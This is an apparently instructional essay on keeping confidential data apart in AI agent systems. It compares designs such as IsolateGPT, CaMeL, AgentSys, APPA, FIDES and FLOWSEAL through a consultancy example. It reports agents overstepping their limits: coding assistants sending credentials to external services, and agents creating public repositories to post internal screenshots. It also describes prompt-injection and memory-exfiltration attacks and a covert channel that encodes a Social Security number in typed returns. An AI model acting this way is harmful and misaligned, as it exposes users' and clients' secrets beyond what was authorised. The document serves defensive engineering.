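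The policy applies to the agent's role. If one agent serves both Ana and Ben under a role that covers both clients' namespaces, the policy can't distinguish between the two people, and the separation again depends on the identifier in the path. The consultancy could give each client's work its own agent role.

AWS accepts shared namespaces if the developer creates them deliberately and specifies which agents may use them. It also recommends an alarm for attempts to read across namespaces, and signatures to detect changes to stored records. If the signature also covers the reader set, the harness can detect a changed label before it admits the item.

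### What account isolation leaves unprotected

Isolation by account stops Ana from searching Ben's memory, but it doesn't limit what Ben's own agent sends to outside tools. An agent often includes remembered facts when it calls a tool, for example by putting a patient's health conditions in a request for an appointment. The tool's operator then learns those facts without breaking into anyone's account.

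Gao and colleagues showed that a malicious tool can exploit this systematically by returning text that leads the agent to send the tool more of the user's memory. They tested simulated agents running on GPT-5-mini with 200 medical conversations in memory. The attack recovered 80% of the records when users called the tool without limit and 47% when they called it 20 times. On two commercial agent platforms loaded with test data, it recovered between 29.5% and 67.5%, depending on the platform and how the attack had to operate.

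A warning in the agent's instructions reduced the 80% to 32.5%, and a language model that screened the tool's responses reduced it to 54%. Gao and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, enforcing the boundary in software by classifying records and restricting each tool to the records it is authorised to receive.

The audience rule can express a strict version of it if the harness counts the operator of every available tool as a viewer. If Ben's agent can call an outside market-data service, V(C) becomes {Ben, the service's operator}, and Birch's files stay out of the context. Keeping them out would make the service useless for much of Ben's work, so the harness may instead admit the files and check each call to the service before sending it.

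### Admitting only what the task needs

An audience check tests whether the viewers may read an item, not whether the task needs it, so even a correct check can admit far too much. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer, a security company, found. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The same file contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

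In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start), which exposed more passwords. In one session, it acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. NordLayer observed the case through its own monitoring product and has a commercial interest in such findings.

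A small test suggests that the behaviour is common. In a post on a personal blog, Roleke describes planting realistic secrets in six software projects, asking coding agents to help set the projects up and logging every message the agents sent out. Every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, this can happen without an attack, because an agent may open a file to find a key's name and so bring the key itself into the context.

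Under data minimisation, the admission check also requires that the task need the item. This works only if the items are small. Admitting a whole configuration file as one item admits every password in it, and admitting a payroll spreadsheet admits every salary, even when Ben needs only the total. The harness can instead offer a tool that returns the total, or split the file into records and check each one separately.

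A credential usually doesn't need to enter the context. The model can write a request such as "list the open changes", and the harness can add the token when it sends the request to GitLab. The harness must also keep the token out of error messages and logs that return to the model. The agent can still misuse a token it can't read, so the token should permit only the actions the task requires.

An agent that can run commands may be able to reach secrets on the same computer even if they are stored outside the project folder. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that such commands can access files outside the project and every environment variable except three named tokens. The secrets have to be somewhere the agent's process can't reach, such as in a separate service that makes requests for the agent.

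Restricting what enters a context blocks some legitimate work. Someone has to predict what each task needs, and if they leave out a cost sheet needed for a market outlook, the agent may write an incomplete outlook that looks complete. The harness can let the agent request more data and check each request, but this adds steps and sometimes a wait for approval.

People may also find a way around the block. In a second TechRadar case, a company's approved connection appeared to prevent an assistant from reading internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new access token would get around this, and it did. TechRadar recommends offering approved routes as well as restrictions. At the consultancy, Ben needs a quick way to request one payroll figure, or he may paste the whole spreadsheet into the chat.

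## Splitting a task across separate contexts

Ben could get his payroll figure without bringing the spreadsheet into the context where he is working. The harness would open a second context that holds only Birch's payroll, get the total from it and pass that total to Ben's context, so the individual salaries would never reach his slides. Other tasks that need data from several scopes can work the same way, with a separate context for each part and only limited results coming back.

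Designers have split tasks across contexts in several ways, mostly to stop prompt injection. Their main concern is text that passes from a document to the context that controls the tools. Builders who also need confidentiality have to judge these designs by a stricter test, because even an accurate, harmless-looking number can leak confidential information if it reaches a context with more readers.

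### One context per application

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), an early design, gives each app its own context. It was built for chat assistants that loaded every installed app into one context, together with the user's conversation. Each app runs in a "spoke" with its own model and memory. A central "hub" receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes on the data the app needs, with the user's permission.

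Spokes can't communicate directly. If an email app needs a file from a cloud drive, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The email spoke tells the hub which function it needs.
2. The hub finds an app that offers the function and sends back the required formats for the request and the reply.
3. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub relays it if the user agrees.
4. The drive's spoke replies in the required format, and the hub asks the user again before delivering the reply.

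Ordinary software relays the messages, so instructions hidden in an email have no effect on that part of the system.

In one test case, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery, then asked a travel app to book a flight to Paris. In a comparison system with one shared context, the model included the surgery in the flight booking. In IsolateGPT, the hub prompted the user for permission before sharing personal data. The user refused, so the travel app had to request the details it needed.

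Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks on both systems, using GPT-4. In the shared context, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, each with a warning. Those attacks succeed only if the user approves the request despite the warning, so 7.6% is an upper limit on the success rate with isolation.

Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for about three quarters of the test queries. Queries that needed several apps took 65 seconds on average with isolation and 30 without it. A sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much with isolation.

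Dividing by app wouldn't separate the consultancy's clients. A file-storage app holds both Arden's and Birch's folders, so its spoke could mix them. The hub also keeps a record of the user's work across all apps, and its language-model planner uses that record. The consultancy would need one spoke for each scope and a hub that stores no client data.

### A planner that never reads the data

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to protect an assistant that reads private email and acts on it. In Chi's summary, *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, a planner model holds the user's instructions, the conversation and the tools, while a worker model reads all the untrusted content and has no tools. A strict, structured channel connects them.

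The pattern can also protect confidential data. If only the worker reads Birch's files, the planner can't quote them, and the worker can't email them because it has no tools. Any leak therefore has to pass through the channel between worker and planner.

CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, converts the user's request into a short program. For Willison's example, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", the program might find the meeting notes, extract the document's name, fetch the file and send it to Bob. CaMeL checks the inputs and outputs of each step so that data goes only where it is allowed. Willison welcomed the design partly because it addresses a flaw in his own pattern.

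The checks matter because a document can misdirect the planner's program even if the planner never reads it. If someone has altered the meeting notes to name Birch's pricing file, the program will fetch that file. A check on the last step can still stop the file from reaching Bob.

A fixed program is less suitable for open-ended work because the planner has to choose the steps before anyone has read the notes. If Bob asked for two documents, a program written for one has no step for the second.

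### A fresh worker for each tool call

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, set out to keep more of that flexibility. They first measured how the timing of an injection affects an ordinary agent. On four-step tasks, injections succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived at the first step, 15% at the second and 6% at the third. The researchers attribute the difference to the model rereading an early injection at every later step.

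In AgentSys, raw tool output never enters the main agent's context. Before a tool runs, the main agent declares the fields to return and their types, such as a name and an email address. The output goes to a new worker, which also receives the declared fields and a list of earlier tool calls. The worker doesn't receive the user's request or the main agent's history. It returns an object with the requested fields, and the harness discards the rest of the worker's context.

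A worker may call further tools, whose output goes to further workers. Before a worker makes a call that could change something, such as sending an email, a separate model checks it. That model sees the user's request and the list of calls but no tool output, so instructions in a malicious document can't reach it directly. If it refuses the call, another model removes any text in the tool output that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times.

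Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with earlier designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, using GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.78% |
| AgentSys with only the separate contexts | 56.1% | 2.19% |

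On ASB, a second benchmark, 4.25% of attacks on AgentSys succeeded. On AgentDojo, most of the protection came from separating the contexts. When Wen and colleagues removed the separation but kept the two checking models, the attack success rate there rose to 8.62%.

IsolateGPT's 6.3% is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' tests, in which it completed as many tasks as the system without isolation. Wen and colleagues attribute the low figure to IsolateGPT's rigid execution paths. The weaker model and different tasks may also have contributed, so neither result establishes how much isolation reduces an agent's usefulness.

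None of these figures measures how much confidential data returns to the main agent. Wen and colleagues describe the results as schema-validated, but their rule accepts any object that parses as JSON, a common data format, even if its fields contain free text. A worker that has read Birch's payroll could return every salary in a field called "notes". Confidential data can also leak through the list of earlier tool calls, which includes their arguments. If the main agent searched for "Birch March price cut", every later worker would learn of the plan. For confidential data, the harness should reject fields the main agent didn't declare, refuse free text and remove arguments the worker doesn't need.

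### One branch from start to finish

In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' monitor for tool calls, an ordinary agent can open a temporary branch when it needs to read something that would restrict its main context, so permanent workers aren't required.

Suppose Pia is planning a workshop for Arden and will send the plan to Ana. Her session has read Arden's files, so its permitted readers are {Ana, Pia}. She wants to know whether Ben can help in the first week of March, and the answer is in Birch's project plan. Reading that plan in the main context would cause label creep, leaving Pia as the only permitted reader. The agent opens a branch instead:

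1. The main context, called the parent, fixes the form of the answer as yes or no. The harness copies the parent's conversation and label into a new context, the child, which therefore starts with Arden's files and the readers {Ana, Pia}.
2. The child opens Birch's project plan. Its readers become {Ana, Pia} ∩ {Ben, Pia} = {Pia}. The parent's readers don't change.
3. The child works out the answer. It may call tools, but the monitor checks each call against the child's label, so it can't write to Ana.
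4. The harness discards the child or returns a result to the parent.

If the harness discards the child, the parent receives nothing and keeps its label. If the child returns ordinary text, that text carries the label {Pia}, and the parent has to accept the narrower label to read it. The child can also return a result in the fixed form, or one that trusted software has cleaned, for example by removing names. The firm's policy then determines the label. In each case where a result returns,

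r(parent after) = r(parent before) ∩ r(result).

If the policy lets {Ana, Pia} receive a yes-or-no answer about Ben's availability, the parent can use the answer and still write to Ana.

The child has to inherit the parent's label because it has the parent's data. With an unrestricted label, it could send Arden's pricing to anyone. Approvals don't pass between parent and child, so if Pia has approved a particular message in the main session, the child can't use her approval.

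Discarding a child context doesn't undo its actions. Any email it sent stays sent, and the log covering all branches still records the email. Branches also need a harness that controls what the model reads, because a gateway that only intercepts tool calls can check those calls but can't create or discard a context.

The designs divide the information as follows:

| Design | What the main context sees | What the context reading the data sees | What may return |
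|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | The user's requests and a record of work across all apps | One app, its history and data the user agrees to share | Messages in declared formats, with the user's consent |
| Dual LLM | Instructions, conversation and tools | Untrusted content, without tools | Structured results |
| CaMeL | The user's request | Untrusted content, without tools | Values that pass the checks on each step |
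| AgentSys | The request, its history and returned objects | Raw tool output, requested fields and earlier tool calls | A JSON object, which may contain free text |
| APPA | Its own conversation and the results it accepts | Everything the parent had, plus the new data | Labelled text, or a cleaned or fixed-form result |

### When the child needs a fresh context

APPA's copy protects the parent from the child's data but gives the child everything the parent had. Pia's branch puts Arden's files and Birch's project plan in one context, which a Chinese wall would forbid. Instructions hidden in Birch's plan would also reach a model that can see Arden's pricing, although the monitor would still check that model's tool calls.

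To keep data from the child agent, the harness has to start it in a fresh context. *LACUNA* (2026), a design in which agent calls are part of an ordinary program, does this with a small function. The new agent sees the prompt the program passes to it and definitions available throughout the file. It doesn't see the caller's local data unless the program explicitly passes it in.

The prompt can still carry confidential data. If a model that has read Arden's files writes "find out whether Birch will charge less than Arden's planned €40", the fresh context then contains Arden's price. The harness therefore has to run the admission check on the prompt too. A prompt written in Arden's context would fail that check for a context restricted to Birch's data, so the harness could instead use a prepared question with a few permitted blanks to fill in, such as a date.

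To compare the clients, Pia could start from a session that has read neither client's files. The harness would open a fresh context each for Arden and Birch, and each context would return its client's planned price change as one of five ranges. Ordinary code could then compare the ranges and show Pia whether both clients plan to move prices in the same direction. No model would have read both sets of files. This works for comparisons that someone can specify in advance. If Pia wants the agent to look for unexpected similarities, she still needs a joint session.

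### How much a typed return can carry

A typed return, such as the yes or no from Pia's branch, limits how much a child can pass back. Kravchenko and colleagues allow yes-or-no values, whole numbers within set limits, decimals with a fixed number of places, choices from a closed list, and collections of these with a maximum size. They reject free text, numbers without set limits, and open-ended lists. The parent must fix the form before the child reads anything, so a malicious document can't cause the child to request a form that holds more information.

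The capacity of a form depends on the number of different values it allows. If its fields allow n₁, n₂, …, nₘ values, then

capacity in bits = log₂(n₁ × n₂ × … × nₘ).

For example, a form with a yes-or-no field, a choice of five options and a whole number from 0 to 99 can be filled in 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000 ways. It can therefore carry at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000).

A child under an attacker's control could use such a form to send three decimal digits at a time. The number field holds two digits, and the ten combinations of the other fields stand for the third. To send 472, the child puts 72 in the number field and selects the combination that means 4. Three returns can therefore carry any nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, and each would pass the form check. The attacker would still need to see the values or something the parent wrote from them.

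Confidential data can also leak when the child is honest. If Birch's new price is one of 1,000 possible amounts, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If Ana only needs to know whether Birch is planning a price cut, one answer is enough.

The harness should therefore limit the total capacity, in bits, of everything a scope returns to a given audience. A 20-bit limit allows two returns of a 10-bit form. Failures also count toward the limit, because an AgentSys worker can return one of several fixed error messages, and each adds a possible value. The time a child takes can also carry information, but Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantees.

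Builders can reduce the capacity by asking for less detail. A choice among five price ranges carries at most 2.3 bits, while an exact price from 1,000 possibilities carries about 10. Even 2.3 bits is too much if the range itself is confidential.

### Valid answers that are false or revealing

Checking an answer's form doesn't show whether the answer is true. Instructions hidden in Birch's project plan could make the child report that Ben is free when he isn't, and "yes" would still pass the check. APPA treats such a result as untrusted unless the firm has explicitly decided to trust results of that kind.

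Builders can limit the harm from a false answer by leaving dangerous values out of the form. In one set of tests, Kravchenko and colleagues had an agent sort email using only the categories "normal" and "spam", so a malicious email couldn't make the agent mark it as important. The agent also couldn't mark urgent emails as important, so it logged suggestions to do so for later review.

A true answer can still reveal confidential information. If the child reports that Ben isn't free, Ana may infer that Birch needs him in the first week of March. Together with the new library template on price cuts, that could be enough for her to guess the plan. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that checking an answer's form doesn't make it suitable for more readers. Someone who understands what the answer implies has to decide in advance who may receive it. The consultancy might reasonably share Ben's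 availability in most months but withhold it before a confidential launch.

### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 trials on two benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks involving planted memories, hijacked actions and attempts to extract data. Bench-Corp, which they designed, has 20 corporate tasks that they also used to test ways to clear blocked calls. Software scored the trials by checking which files had changed and which messages the agent had sent, so no language model had to judge the results.

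No attack succeeded in the 1,320 trials that ran with APPA's full protections. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. With enforcement switched off, 30% to 39.5% of attacks on Bench-Corp succeeded, so weak attacks don't explain the lack of successful ones under full protection. However, the trials repeated 44 task designs many times, and other kinds of attack might still succeed.

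When the researchers removed branches, GPT-5.6 Luna's task completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88.0% to 56.5%, though still no attack succeeded. In one task, the agent has to check that an employee's personnel record is on file, then send a routine update to the whole company. If it reads the record in its main context, it loses permission to send the update. If it reads the record in a branch, it can still send the update.

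This drop would probably also be smaller in ordinary office work. Kravchenko and colleagues measured it with only one model and ran the full system before the version without branches.

Some failures on AgentThreatBench came from typed returns. In three memory tasks, the agents nearly always failed because the correct typed answer lacked the exact phrase the scoring software required. A person might well have accepted those answers.

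Kravchenko and colleagues also tested FIDES, a rival system that tracks labels and restricts tool calls. On Bench-Corp, two versions completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. The researchers wrote the FIDES policies and left out several rules that the tasks depend on, such as who may receive a message and whether the agent may send it twice, so these results don't show what FIDES could do with better policies. Under standard prompts on AgentThreatBench, one FIDES version completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek V4 Flash (72.5% against 64.2%), although one of its 120 trials ended in a successful attack.

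### Subagents that save space and subagents that enforce a boundary

A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts in a separate context. Developers often use subagents to save space in the main context or to finish work faster. *SmoothAgent* (2026), for example, speeds up the handover by preparing the subagent's context while the main agent is still writing the subagent's instructions. A subagent can serve either purpose well even if it can open every file the main agent can.

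In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw and three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Data sometimes dropped out of a context incidentally, when a user asked for a summary or the context became too long, but none of the four agents had a policy for deliberately keeping data apart. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, and explicit channels for data to enter and leave.

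Likewise, a subagent that starts without Birch's files is only incidentally isolated if it can open Birch's folder later.

Pirch and colleagues tested the four agents with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model. In one attack, one user gave the agent a secret and another user asked for it. All four agents disclosed it within three attempts. In another attack, one skill (an add-on that tells an agent how to do a task) wrote a secret to a file, and a second skill read it. This worked on all three agents to which the test applied. Separate contexts alone would not have prevented this leak because the secret passed through a file.

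With GPT-5.5, IronClaw retrieved the other user's secret but returned only a redacted version. The data had already crossed between users, so only the model's judgement prevented full disclosure.

If the consultancy wants a subagent to enforce the boundary around Birch's data, the harness has to control more than the subagent's starting context:

- The subagent's credentials and tools should open only Birch's files, whatever the main agent is allowed to open.
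- It needs its own working folder, memory and cache, because a file in a shared folder can bypass the limits on its return.
- Its prompt has to pass the admission check, and its result needs a fixed form, a label and a limit on repeated requests.
- The main agent must not have access to the subagent's full log, which contains the same confidential text that the typed return was meant to leave behind.

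## Checking what leaves a compartment

An agent whose context holds only permitted data may still send it to the wrong place. Ana's agent needs Arden's pricing to write her memo, so the admission check lets the pricing in. That check doesn't stop the agent from posting the memo on a public web page. The boundary therefore also needs a release check, in which the harness tests every message and tool call before it takes effect.

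### Internal screenshots in public repositories

Researchers at Glow Labs found this failure on a large scale and named it PixelLeak. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, the images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 public GitHub repositories. Some of the images showed customer billing records or unreleased features.

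During ordinary work, developers asked agents to prove that a user interface fix had worked, and the agents took screenshots for the reviewers. GitHub accepts image uploads for a code review only through a browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the images in a public repository. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted a utility company's billing records there. The security team missed it because the agent ran on the employee's laptop, outside the company's GitHub organisation. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

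Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5, which created a public repository when it couldn't attach images from a private one. The researchers didn't name the affected organisations, so outsiders can't easily check the count.

An admission check would have passed these screens, because the agents needed them for the work. The mistake was where the agents put them. Some of these destinations didn't exist until an agent created them, so a list of forbidden destinations can't catch them all. The harness has to treat any destination it doesn't recognise as public.

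### From destination to decision

When the agent tries to send or write something, the harness does the following:

1. It holds the call before anything happens.
2. It works out D, everyone who could read the result. For an email, D includes every member of a mailing list. For an online tool, it includes the tool's operator.
3. It finds r(x), the permitted readers of the outgoing data x. Unless the harness has tracked x separately, r(x) is the reader set of the whole context.
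4. It allows the call if D ⊆ r(x). Otherwise it blocks the call or asks someone with authority to declassify the data.
5. If the action waits in a queue, it repeats the check just before sending, because the recipients or the approval may have changed.

| Action | Who could read the result | Permitted readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's session emails Arden's pricing to Pia | Pia | Ana, Pia | Allow |
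| Ana's session saves a lesson in the methods library | Ana, Ben, Pia | Ana, Pia | Block or ask |
| Ana's session posts a screenshot in a new public repository | Everyone | Ana, Pia | Block |
| Pia's joint session tells Ana that a meeting has moved | Ana | Pia | Ask |

An ordinary reply to the user also releases data from the compartment. Girrens and Wang's SPA checks each item shown to the user against a policy for the display, just as it checks data sent to a tool. This matters most in a shared channel, where a reply to one user also reaches everyone else in the channel.

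Permission to read a file doesn't include permission to send it on. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent designs, treat these as separate decisions. They also describe how a correct decision can get lost on its way to execution. A user permits the agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this accurately. It then gives the agent a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service accepts the credential, as it should, and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. If P is the set of effects the user approved and E is the set that the credentials and checks actually permit, the restriction survives only if

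E ⊆ P.

The consultancy could meet this condition for email by keeping the mail credential in the component that makes the release check, so the agent can't send mail any other way. An agent that can run commands has many other ways to send data, so the check has to cover its network requests too. A check on the email tool wouldn't have stopped PixelLeak. Some of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey intercept a browser's requests or confine the process a tool runs in.

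### Tools that read and send in one call

Some tools fetch data and send it in one step. Suppose Pia's new session has read only the methods library, so its permitted readers are {Ana, Ben, Pia}. She asks the agent to forward the latest pricing file to Ana. The agent calls a forwarding tool with the search phrase "latest pricing" and Ana's address. Neither argument is confidential and Ana may read everything in the context, so a check on the call alone passes. The tool then finds Birch's file and sends it to Ana.

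The harness has to judge the call by the label it will have after the read:

r(after) = r(context) ∩ r(arguments) ∩ r(everything the tool reads).

Here that is {Ana, Ben, Pia} ∩ {Ben, Pia} = {Ben, Pia}. Ana isn't in the set, so the harness blocks the call.

The simplest solution is to split the tool into one that returns the file with its label and one that sends it, so that the harness checks the sending separately. If that isn't possible, trusted code can find the file, check its label and send exactly that file. If nobody can tell in advance which file the tool will open, the harness has to intersect the reader sets of all the files the tool could open.

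A system can easily add labels too late to stop a leak. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. Its general loop uses the labels of a call and its arguments to check whether the call is allowed, runs the tool, then adds the labels of whatever the tool read to the result. The added labels protect later calls, but not the current one if the tool has already sent the data it read. A builder who copies the loop needs a stricter policy for tools that both read and send data.

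Such a policy depends on knowing what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list what a tool may read, what it may send and who may receive it. If a contract leaves out an effect, the check will miss it. A supplier can also start forwarding data to another company without changing the tool's name or arguments, so someone has to review the contract whenever the tool changes.

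### How FIDES hides values from the planner

FIDES labels data with a reader set and a trust level, and combines labels as APPA does. If a tool returns a value whose label is stricter than the context's, FIDES stores the value outside the context and shows the planning model only a variable name.

Suppose Pia asks the agent to send Ben a summary of Birch's project plan, then send Ana a workshop agenda:

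1. A tool reads the plan. The planner sees only the name `plan_1`, which carries the label {Ben, Pia}. Its own context keeps the label {Ana, Ben, Pia}.
2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise `plan_1`. The summary becomes `summary_1` and inherits the label {Ben, Pia}.
3. The planner sends `summary_1` to Ben. The software replaces the name with the text and checks that text's label. Ben may read it, so the message goes out.
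4. The planner writes the agenda and sends it to Ana. Its context has never contained the plan, so this message goes out too.

If the planner had sent `summary_1` to Ana by mistake, the software would have blocked the message. An ordinary agent would have read the plan into its main context at step 1, and label creep would have blocked the agenda at step 4. The planner can open a variable when it has to, but its context then takes on the variable's label. It can also get a yes-or-no answer from the isolated model. FIDES records in the label that the answer is limited to yes or no, so a policy can treat it more leniently.

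Costa and colleagues define two rules for tool calls. The trust rule requires that no untrusted text influenced the call. The recipient rule, which is the release check described above, requires that every recipient is allowed to read the data. They note that a system could apply the trust rule alone, assuming that any disclosure from a fully trusted context is intentional. Using the trust rule alone is reasonable against prompt injection, but it doesn't protect confidentiality from the model's own mistakes. In Pia's joint session, every document might be trusted, and the agent could still mention Birch's price cut in a note to Ana. A compartment should therefore always apply the recipient rule.

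On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without checks. FIDES allowed 21 with its checks off and none with them on. The checks also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. Without attacks or checks, the ordinary agent completed 70% to 99% of tasks, depending on which of four simulated settings it worked in. With checks on, it averaged about 42% and FIDES about 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's lead grew to 16 percentage points.

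These tests hid values because they were untrusted, not because they were confidential, so they don't show how well a planner works when most of a firm's documents are hidden from it.

The formal guarantee covers data that flows directly into a message, but not what an observer can learn from which actions the agent takes. If the agent reads Birch's plan and then doesn't send Ana her usual Monday reminder, she may learn something from not getting it, and there is no message to check. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent has read a secret.

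### Dropping labels that seem unnecessary

FIDES treats everything in the context as a source of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) considers this the only safe assumption for now. A note from Pia's joint session therefore still has the label {Pia}, even if it only moves Arden's workshop.

With permissive propagation, software drops the labels of inputs it classifies as having no influence on the output. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). As Costa and colleagues summarise it, the software finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from only those messages. If Arden's project plan were the only influence on Pia's note, the new note would have the label {Ana, Pia} and could go straight to Ana.

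The judgement may be wrong, for example, if the agent moved the workshop because Birch announces its price cut that week. If the software then keeps the original note and only relaxes its label, the harness sends Ana a sentence influenced by Birch's plan. Regenerating the note without the plan is safer, because the model then can't quote it. But the software had access to the plan when it chose the inputs for the new note, so even that choice might reveal a little.

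*GIF* (2026) measures how strongly a passage influences the output. It slightly alters the numbers that represent the passage inside the model and measures how much the output probabilities change. A builder could then ask for approval only when the influence is large. However, someone has to set the threshold, and a single bit of information is enough to tell Ana that a price cut is coming. Small alterations may also affect the output differently than removing the plan would.

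### When the model decides what to release

A builder might instead tell the model when it may share data and rely on it to follow the instructions. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, with recipients who try to obtain someone else's data. Their main example was a set of instructions from SPR, an earlier project that used automated search to improve attacks and defences against each other. Under these instructions, the agent must check the sender's identity whenever a request for information arrives, ask the data's owner for consent, and wait for a reply from the owner's own account.

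These instructions kept leakage to between 1.9% and 3.0% of sensitive items under attacks from the SPR search. Shim and colleagues then tried three new kinds of request, none of which used prompt injection. One presented disclosure as routine shared work, another let the attacker infer facts from what the agent left unchanged, and the third separated the request from the place where the answer would appear. Leakage rose to between 43.8% and 75.6%. The agent often didn't recognise these as requests for information, so it didn't start the consent procedure. Another round of the search produced stricter instructions, but leakage under the new requests was still between 39.7% and 69.7%.

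FLOWSEAL, their alternative, moves the start of the check into software:

1. The data's owner or an automated process registers each sensitive record, with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. Software called the interceptor handles every tool call. It tracks which records could have influenced an output, starting from the assumption that all of them could.
3. When the agent writes or shares something, the interceptor identifies the content and the destination. It lets content through to trusted recipients and blocks anything addressed to recipients on a blacklist.
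4. For anyone else, it collects the records that the recipient isn't authorised to receive. If there are any, a separate model call compares them with the proposed output and answers SAFE or BLOCKED.
5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent receives an error telling it to rewrite the message or ask the owner for consent.

The agent also gets instructions and functions for finding protected records and requesting consent, but the interceptor runs even if the agent ignores them.

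FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across eight kinds of attack and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks. The most useful prompt-based defence, a simpler set of SPR instructions, completed 75.9% of ordinary tasks but leaked between 13.3% and 54.7% of items under the new requests. With the instructions from the main example, the agent completed only 44.7% of tasks. Most tests used simulated applications and DeepSeek-V3.2. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the new attacks obtained 34.7% of items from an agent with a purely advisory privacy checker and none from one with FLOWSEAL.

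### The model call inside FLOWSEAL

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised destination unless the separate model call wrongly answers SAFE. The interceptor therefore guarantees that a check takes place, while a language model still decides the result. They measured how much each part contributes by removing it and repeating the test with requests disguised as shared work:

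| Version | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FLOWSEAL | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the agent's instructions | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Model call replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Model call replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

With "always block", the agent completed no tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and no owner answered requests for consent. The full version therefore completed a task only when the model call returned SAFE.

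This call's task is easier than the agent's because its input is only the protected records and the proposed output, so the requester can't sway it with a story about why the disclosure is proper. It can still miss a reworded fact, and Shim and colleagues expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. In one failed test, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered as protected. The proposed output might also repeat text that the requester wrote, including instructions aimed at the checker, but the study excluded prompt injection.

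The 72.4% figure covers only tasks that need no confidential data. When the owner was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL delivered 32.7% of the items the recipient should have received, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the prompt-based defences tested. Its agent also asked for consent less often. A consultancy that shares confidential work every day would notice the undelivered items more than the small loss on ordinary tasks.

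Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES. In Costa and colleagues' design, ordinary software checks the labels before each call, contrary to Shim and colleagues' claim that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model. The two systems could work together, with FIDES-style labels settling the cases where every recipient may read the data and a content checker sorting the remaining messages before a person sees them.

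### Who may declassify

A blocked message can go out only if someone with the right authority declassifies the data. Pia is senior and may read everything, but she may not share Birch's plan with Ana if Birch's contract forbids it. She can approve a note that moves a meeting, because she can judge that it reveals nothing about Birch. Only Birch could approve disclosing the price cut itself.

The harness has to check who gave an approval as well as what the answer was. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a source may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for external release. That one-bit answer can release a whole confidential document, so the harness should ignore a "yes" that came from a line in a retrieved file.

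An approval should also apply to one exact text and one set of recipients. If the agent changes the wording of a note after Pia approves it, her approval doesn't cover the new version. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey ties each approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate component holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description.

### Approval fatigue and Prudentia

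People who receive many approval requests may start to accept them without reading them. If Pia's joint session produces forty notes to Ana and thirty-nine of them only reschedule meetings, Pia may well approve the one that mentions Birch.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measure how far a system can reduce these requests. They count v, the number of calls in a task that fail the policy check and so need a person's approval. They then report

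TCR@k = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without asking anyone for approval. A second measure is the total number of approvals needed across all completed tasks. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asks before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals, averaged over five runs. Adding label checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8.

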